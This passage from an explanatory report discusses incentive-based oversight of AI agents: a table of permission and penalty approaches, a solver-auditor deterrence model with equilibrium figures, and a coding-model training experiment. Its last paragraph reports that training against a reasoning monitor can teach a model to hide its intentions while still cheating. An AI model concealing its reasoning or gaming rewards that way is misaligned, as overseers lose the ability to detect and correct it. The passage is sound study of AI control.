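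The promise of future permissions could motivate an agent that has no interest in money, as long as access to tools or tasks helps it pursue its objective. An agent that cares only about the present, or whose objective needs no further access, will not respond.

| Approach | What the designer must know | What must be true of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid listed actions | Every action that could cause the harm | It cannot get around the block |
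| Permit only listed actions | Which actions are safe, alone and together | It cannot get around the block |
| Choose the best permissions | The likely objectives and abilities as well | It chooses as predicted among permitted actions |
| Fine violations | An upper limit on the gain, and the chance of detection | It gives weight to the fine |
| Share the output | One method the agent could use, and its cost | It values its share and cannot cause large losses |
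| Set caps or rewards by test results | Likely types, and which can imitate which | Its preferences are consistent |

### Penalties without knowing the objective

Human law works with little knowledge of people's objectives. A court can deter theft without finding out why each thief steals. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI. They start from the economist Gary Becker's theory that offenders weigh their gain against the probability and severity of punishment.

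In their model, an AI solver answers questions and an AI auditor chooses which answers to check. The solver gains *W* from giving a bad answer, such as a confident guess. Let *p* be the chance of an audit and *G* the gap between the reward for a good answer and the reward for a bad answer that the auditor catches. The solver does better by giving a good answer if *pG* > *W*, the same deterrence condition as for the language-model firms. The designer needs to know how large *W* could be, but not where it comes from.

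The difficulty is that the auditor also responds to incentives. Suppose it gets *c* for catching a bad answer, pays *k* for each audit and loses *f* for a false alarm. Auditing is worthwhile only while the share of good answers is below

(*c* − *k*)/(*c* + *f*).

If *c* is 1, *k* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.5, this share is 60%. Once more than 60% of answers are good, the auditor gains by checking less, and the solver can then give more bad answers without being caught. In equilibrium, 60% of answers are good and the auditor checks a share *W*/*G* of all answers. If *W* is 1 and *G* is 5, the auditor checks 20%. Doubling *G* halves the audits to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 60%. To improve the answers, the designer has to change the auditor's incentives. For example, raising *c* to 10 would raise the share of good answers to 94%.

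Learning systems generally do not settle into this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. A separate program, which did not need to estimate *W*, repeatedly picked one of eight sets of rewards, let both systems train under it, and measured how well the results matched the designer's stated priorities.

They tested this on programming problems with a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver could write code or decline to answer. With adaptive rewards, the share of all responses that were wrong attempts fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, or without an auditor, it stayed around 60%. On a separate benchmark, wrong attempts came to 57%, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward. But the solver also declined much more often there and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be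 due to chance.

Programming suits this approach unusually well, because running the code shows whether an answer is right. A designer who can't recognise a bad outcome can't penalise it, however much they know about deterrence. The penalties also worked by changing the solver's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which makes this internal shaping in the terms used for the other cases. The result doesn't show that an agent that has finished training and has an opaque objective would respond to a fine.

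Penalties in training can also produce unwanted behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while still cheating. A penalty can also only act on differences that appear in training. In CoinRun, a penalty for missing the coin would have pushed the agents towards the end of the level just as strongly as towards the coin, because the two were always in the same place.
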